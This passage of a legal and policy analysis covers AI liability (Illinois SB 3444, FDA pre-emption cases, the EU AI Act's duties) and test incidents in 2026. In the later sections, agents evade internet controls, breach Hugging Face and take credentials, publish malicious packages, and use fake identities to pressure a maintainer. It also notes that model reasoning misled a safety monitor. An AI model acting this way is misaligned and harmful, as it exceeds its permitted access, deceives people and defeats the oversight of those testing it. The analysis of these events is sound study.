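Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the company's state of mind, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty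 indefensible".

The critics of SB 3444 were right. The Price-Anderson Act also caps what the nuclear industry owes, but it guarantees victims a fund in exchange, and reactors need a licence. The bill offered victims no fund and gave no regulator the power to refuse developers a licence.

By May OpenAI had changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the safe harbour, according to *It's just a bill* (2026) on Capitol Fax, an Illinois politics blog. She said that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward harmonised standards and had said nothing about the safe harbour. Both companies endorsed SB 315, which became law. The last step listed for SB 3444 in the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), was a committee deadline of 24 April, and no report of a vote had appeared by early December.

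### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

A state legislature can cancel tort claims under its own law, and Congress can cancel them in every state at once, which is called pre-emption. Two Supreme Court cases about medical products, decided a year apart, show how much pre-emption depends on the wording of the federal statute.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst inside Charles Riegel's artery, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale. Riegel and his wife sued, arguing that its design and label were defective. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against them. Congress had barred states in 1976 from imposing requirements on medical devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Court held that duties under tort law count as requirements. Patients can still sue a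 manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Diana Levine, a Vermont musician whose forearm was amputated after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug that reached an artery and caused gangrene. The drug's FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not forbid the clinic's method of injection. A jury awarded her about $7 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. Congress had never passed a clause preempting such lawsuits over prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The FDA's approval set a minimum standard, and the company remained responsible for keeping the warning adequate.

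The depth of the federal review also matters. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each device that went through the process in *Riegel*, but about 20 hours on devices it cleared because they resembled older ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a woman sue over a pacemaker part cleared this way. The FDA had checked that the part was similar to existing products, not that it was safe.

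Pre-emption makes sense for AI only if a public authority has done the work that a court would otherwise do. When someone loses the right to sue over a catheter, an agency with the power to keep it off the market has at least examined it in detail. Under SB 3444, a developer could have earned its immunity by letting a federal agency run tests, whatever the results. Under *Riegel*'s reasoning, a clause in a national AI law that overrides state "requirements" could also end negligence suits by injured people, even if it seems aimed at statutes like SB 53, unless Congress expressly preserves those suits.

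### Federal action without a federal statute

Opponents of state AI laws have sought such an override for some time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. New York's was the first major state AI law signed after the order.

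An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to act. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a federal law displacing the three state acts. The order has even less effect on tort law. The lawyer Lena Kempe argued in *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that courts would keep holding AI companies accountable even as Washington pulled back from regulation, and cited the *Garcia* ruling on Character.AI as evidence.

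All three acts also let officials designate a federal standard that developers can follow in place of state duties. In California and New York, it would replace only the duty to report incidents. In Illinois, it could replace the whole act, but it would have to require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The standard can be a guidance document rather than a statute. Designating one would not affect negligence claims.

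Meanwhile, the federal government has stopped the release of models by other means. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that these measures amounted to a licensing system in practice.

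This power is faster than anything in the state laws. It resembles the property rule that a claimant could hardly get from a court, with the government holding the right to refuse. An applicant for a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence, by contrast, can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published criteria, a developer cannot know which safeguards would satisfy officials, and the public cannot tell whether officials withdrew a model because it was dangerous or allowed one because they favoured its maker. SB 1047 would also have let the authorities stop a release, but only if the attorney general proved to a judge that the risk was unreasonable.

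The administration's other instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises that Trump and a group of companies signed on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

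If the companies keep to these dates, outside auditors will be at work a year before Illinois requires them. The companies will have hired them a month before the minimum standards are settled, and the value of their reports will depend on those standards. A company that ignores the accord will break no law. It could still be sued for deceiving the public, as OpenAI is being sued by state attorneys general over an earlier promise to spend more computing power on safety research. Such a suit would concern what the company told people about its safety work, not whether the model was safe enough to release.

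## The EU AI Act and the AI agents that attacked real systems

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American state laws. It requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks those models create, and it lets the European Commission decide whether they have done enough. The first hard cases arose in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) attacked outside computer systems while a government institute or their developers were testing them.

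### What the Act requires of model providers

Besides the Article 50 rules on marking synthetic content, the Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider that releases a model openly is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

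Systemic risk is the risk that the most advanced AI capabilities could seriously damage public health, safety or society across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk, and the Commission can add other models. Article 55 also requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave; assess and mitigate their systemic risks; report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the models and the equipment they run on against attack.

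These duties are vague, but a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes them more specific. A provider that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risks. It must always consider four: weapons capable of mass casualties, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, tests the model against those limits, and sends the AI Office a report before release. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

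OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Providers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show that they comply by some other adequate means. Signing is not a full defence, although the Commission takes a provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

The EU AI Act resembles California's approach in letting providers write their own frameworks, but the Commission can find that leaving a precaution out of the framework is itself a violation of Article 55. In this respect, the Act is closer to the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047.

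The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking a duty intentionally or negligently, ignoring a request or supplying misleading information.

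For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the 3% maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of sales, compared with ten minutes of sales for California's maximum. The $100 million safeguards in the earlier example would be worth buying if the developer saw more than a 1-in-15 chance of the maximum fine. A start-up with $400 million in sales would owe at most €15 million, so even a certain fine would not justify the safeguards. The Commission's power to withdraw a model matters more than the fine for a company that size.

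### Three sets of incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests what the most capable models could do in the wrong hands. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to the *Incident Report* on AISI's investigation, the institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

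In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended the tests within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began. It found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

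By then OpenAI had disclosed a worse incident from its own cybersecurity tests. Agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, worked together without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The company called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

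Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). In August it found a fourth, from January. According to Anthropic's later assessment, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open in tests that an outside partner had built, though press reports often describe the agents as having escaped. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

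| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | AISI | Anthropic, using tests a partner had built | OpenAI |
| Internet access | Deliberately on | Open by mistake | Agents got around the controls |
| Effect on outsiders | Malicious code refused, no harm found | Systems entered, user data taken, records deleted | Servers entered, credentials and some private data taken |
| How it came to light | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic | Anthropic reviewed its records, up to seven months later | Hugging Face disclosed a breach three days before OpenAI's own alert |

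### What the maintainer could refuse

The maintainer in AISI's case already had something like a property rule, because nobody could add code to the project without approval. Mythos 5 tried to get that approval by fraud, and approval given to invented people would hardly have counted as consent. But the maintainer refused, so the law would have to offer something more than that refusal.

American courts sometimes treat unwanted computer traffic as trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered a price-comparison company to stop sending automated queries to eBay's auction site. The queries made up only about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but the judge reasoned that if he allowed them, other companies would do the same and the site would suffer.

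The California Supreme Court made such claims harder in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent six rounds of emails criticizing Intel to as many as 35,000 company addresses. The court ruled 4–3 for him because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor threatened to impair them. The time employees spent reading and discussing the emails did not count as harm to the computers.

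On that reasoning the maintainer has no claim, since the attack took some time and caused some worry but impaired nothing. The servers also belong to GitHub, which hosts the project and invites people to propose changes. GitHub has a somewhat better case, since it confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service. But removing what the agents had left behind was a quicker remedy, and AISI helped GitHub do that. If thousands of test agents were opening fake accounts every day, GitHub could make the argument that eBay won with.

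Computer misuse law is no more useful to the maintainer. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates criminal offences but no right to damages, and its basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. Nobody at AISI intended an attack on the project, and prosecutors cannot charge a model.

Hugging Face's position is much stronger, because the agents entered its servers and took credentials. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. That law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes it to be accessed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops AI developers and users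 from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The new law rules out the most obvious excuse, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI's own account gives this some support, since it says one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company says that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what this meant. A court could decide that knowing agents had reached the internet is not the same as knowing they would break into another company, which would defeat the claim.

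LASST may also have trouble showing that it can sue, because the computer crime law gives its civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computers or data. Hugging Face would be the natural claimant. LASST's suit asks for an order to keep OpenAI's agents from hacking again, which would be useful to other companies (*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, Constantin, 2026). California sued OpenAI over the same attack on 16 November, and OpenAI complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc, 2026). A state can usually enforce its laws without having been hacked itself.

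### A negligence claim without damage

Negligence looks more promising at first, because AISI has supplied much of the evidence that it was careless. It wrote that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. It had allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

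AISI could answer that it needed these conditions to find out what the models can do, and that it had no reason to expect an attack on strangers. It couldn't make the second argument next time, because a court would now expect any tester to know about these incidents. AISI (2026) itself says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

The claim fails because negligence requires damage and the maintainer suffered none that a court would recognise. Suppose instead that the maintainer had accepted the code, and 2,000 businesses had installed it and spent $20,000 each on repairs, or $40 million in total. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic are reluctant to make one stranger compensate another for purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost customers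 when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. The businesses that installed the code would have to persuade a court that their corrupted systems counted as damaged property.

They would also have to choose a defendant. AISI designed and ran the test, while Anthropic trained the model and let AISI use it without the filters. Each could blame the other, and an experiment by AISI's own researchers suggests that both would be partly right.

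Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation without internet access. Before letting Mythos 5 continue, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model kept attacking in every replay they observed with all 16 additions, although when they asked it separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm real people. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

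Written instructions are an easy precaution, but they sometimes failed in these results, so reasonable care probably requires a tester to cut the connection or watch it closely. A developer whose model carries on after clear signs that its target is a real person has also contributed to the harm. An English court could hold the tester and the developer each liable for the whole loss and let them divide it between themselves. AISI is part of the British state, which people can sue for negligence in English courts much as they would a private employer. An American business suing at home would first have to overcome the immunity that protects foreign governments.

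Hugging Face would have fewer of these problems if it sued OpenAI, because OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and owned the infrastructure that the agents escaped from. The victims of Anthropic's models would have to address the role of the partner that built the faulty tests, although Anthropic ran those tests and could hardly disclaim all responsibility for what its models did.

### The exemption for research and testing

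Enforcing the AI Act does not require an injured party, but the Act has an exemption that might cover all of these incidents. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before release. Lawmakers wanted to let companies and universities experiment without filing reports on every prototype.

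Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the exemption protects the companies. Those who think it does point out that the incidents happened during tests. Their case is strongest for OpenAI's internal research model, which was never for sale. Three of Anthropic's incidents also easily fit the exemption's wording if, as the company says, its cybersecurity evaluations took place before release. The fourth involved an early version of a model.

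The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a real company has left the simulation. The companies would answer that the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which implies a deliberate trial. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic meant to test its models on outsiders. Their reading of the definition is the better one, though it oddly means that a planned trial on willing participants faces stricter rules than an accidental attack on people who never agreed to take part.

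The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that a model's life begins with its main training run. On that reading, once a provider sells a model, its duties cover what happened while it was building the model. If OpenAI released a product based on the same training run as its research model, the Hugging Face attack would be part of the product's history, and OpenAI would have to account for it in its risk assessment.

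The Commission could also try to apply the Act to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents reproduced part of the attack and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the model was already on the EU market, the exemption for work before release would not cover it. The same would be true of Mythos 5 in AISI's test. But in that case the Commission would be holding Anthropic responsible for a test that a foreign government designed, even though the Act and the code both encourage providers to let outsiders examine their models. A provider that expected a fine whenever an outside test went wrong would give testers a more restricted version of its model or fewer chances to test it.

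The attacks took place in or before July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so the companies will presumably argue that it cannot fine them for conduct in that period. The Commission could avoid this argument by focusing on shortcomings that continued after 2 August, such as an incomplete risk assessment or a late report.

### What the Commission has done

Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president, disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that the office had found the documents the companies published voluntarily insufficient.

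Most recently, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Its sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had breached any organisations based in the EU. They also thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is the Article 55 argument. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

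If the agents harmed an organisation in the EU, the Commission would find it easier to act politically, and probably legally too, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level". A single breach at one platform may not be such a risk, but the Commission could argue that it was evidence of a larger danger, since a model able to breach Hugging Face could also breach a hospital network or a bank.

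### Near misses and self-reporting

The best argument for duties like these is that they can apply when nobody has been hurt. An authority can learn almost as much about a model from an attack that fails because one maintainer was alert as from one that succeeds, but a court has nothing to compensate after a failed attack. The American state laws would probably not have required a report on AISI's incident either, because it caused no death or injury. Whether the EU's code requires a report in such cases is less clear than it should be. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property, and the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. The attack on the maintainer breached nothing, so Anthropic could argue that it had nothing to report.

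The Hugging Face attack was clearly a breach. The five-day reporting period would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models, and OpenAI announced this publicly the next day. A team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but no other company's systems had been breached by then, so this was not an incident under the code. If the period had started in late May, any report in July would have been more than a month late. A duty to report serious loss of control over a model, even without damage, would have covered the May warning, which mattered most.

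Regulation has not been quick. The table counts days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Step | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discloses its first three incidents | 30 July | 9 |
| OpenAI publishes its full technical report | 26 August | 36 |
| LASST sues OpenAI | 29 September | 70 |
| Commission's requests for information become public | 14 October | 85 |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 118 |
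| Bloomberg reports that investigations are in preparation | 4 December | 136 |

A private suit therefore came before the first public sign of action by the Commission. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, which gained its powers only 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure and may have sent its questions before they became public. Its investigation of X over Grok, which is still undecided, is stronger evidence that it is slow. Meanwhile, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all tightened their tests without being ordered to. AISI now has to justify giving agents internet access each time. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before they test its unreleased models without safeguards, and OpenAI has restricted internet access and spent more on monitoring.

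The Act's duty to evaluate models would not necessarily have prevented the attacks either. Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not warn it of misbehaviour this severe, because none combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In one such test it has built since, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic is unsure how well the result carries over to real situations. A regulator can ask every developer for figures like these only after somebody has thought of the test.

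A deeper objection is that the Commission mostly learns about what providers choose to look for. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the January incident. A later search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Even a provider that searches honestly can overlook something, because developers use automated monitors to read a model's reasoning, and that reasoning can mislead the monitors. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

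Ramakrishnan's worry about liability also applies to fines. A company that expected a penalty for each incident it discovered would have had good reason to stop searching at 141,000 records. The companies have so far been more candid than this suggests. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that description and now blames its models' reckless behaviour and biased reasoning. Both companies also let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. But they chose METR and agreed the terms, and a company with more to hide might not have invited anyone.

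The Commission can reduce this problem by choosing what to punish. If it fined OpenAI mainly because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, other developers would learn to look less hard for such attacks. If it fined a developer for failing to monitor its tests, or for not passing on a team's warning for weeks, searching would become cheaper than not searching. It can also check a provider's account against other evidence, by testing the model itself or by asking an outside victim such as Hugging Face what it saw. The maintainer would still receive nothing from a fine, but of the three instruments, only regulation gives an official a reason to ask what would have happened if the maintainer had said yes.
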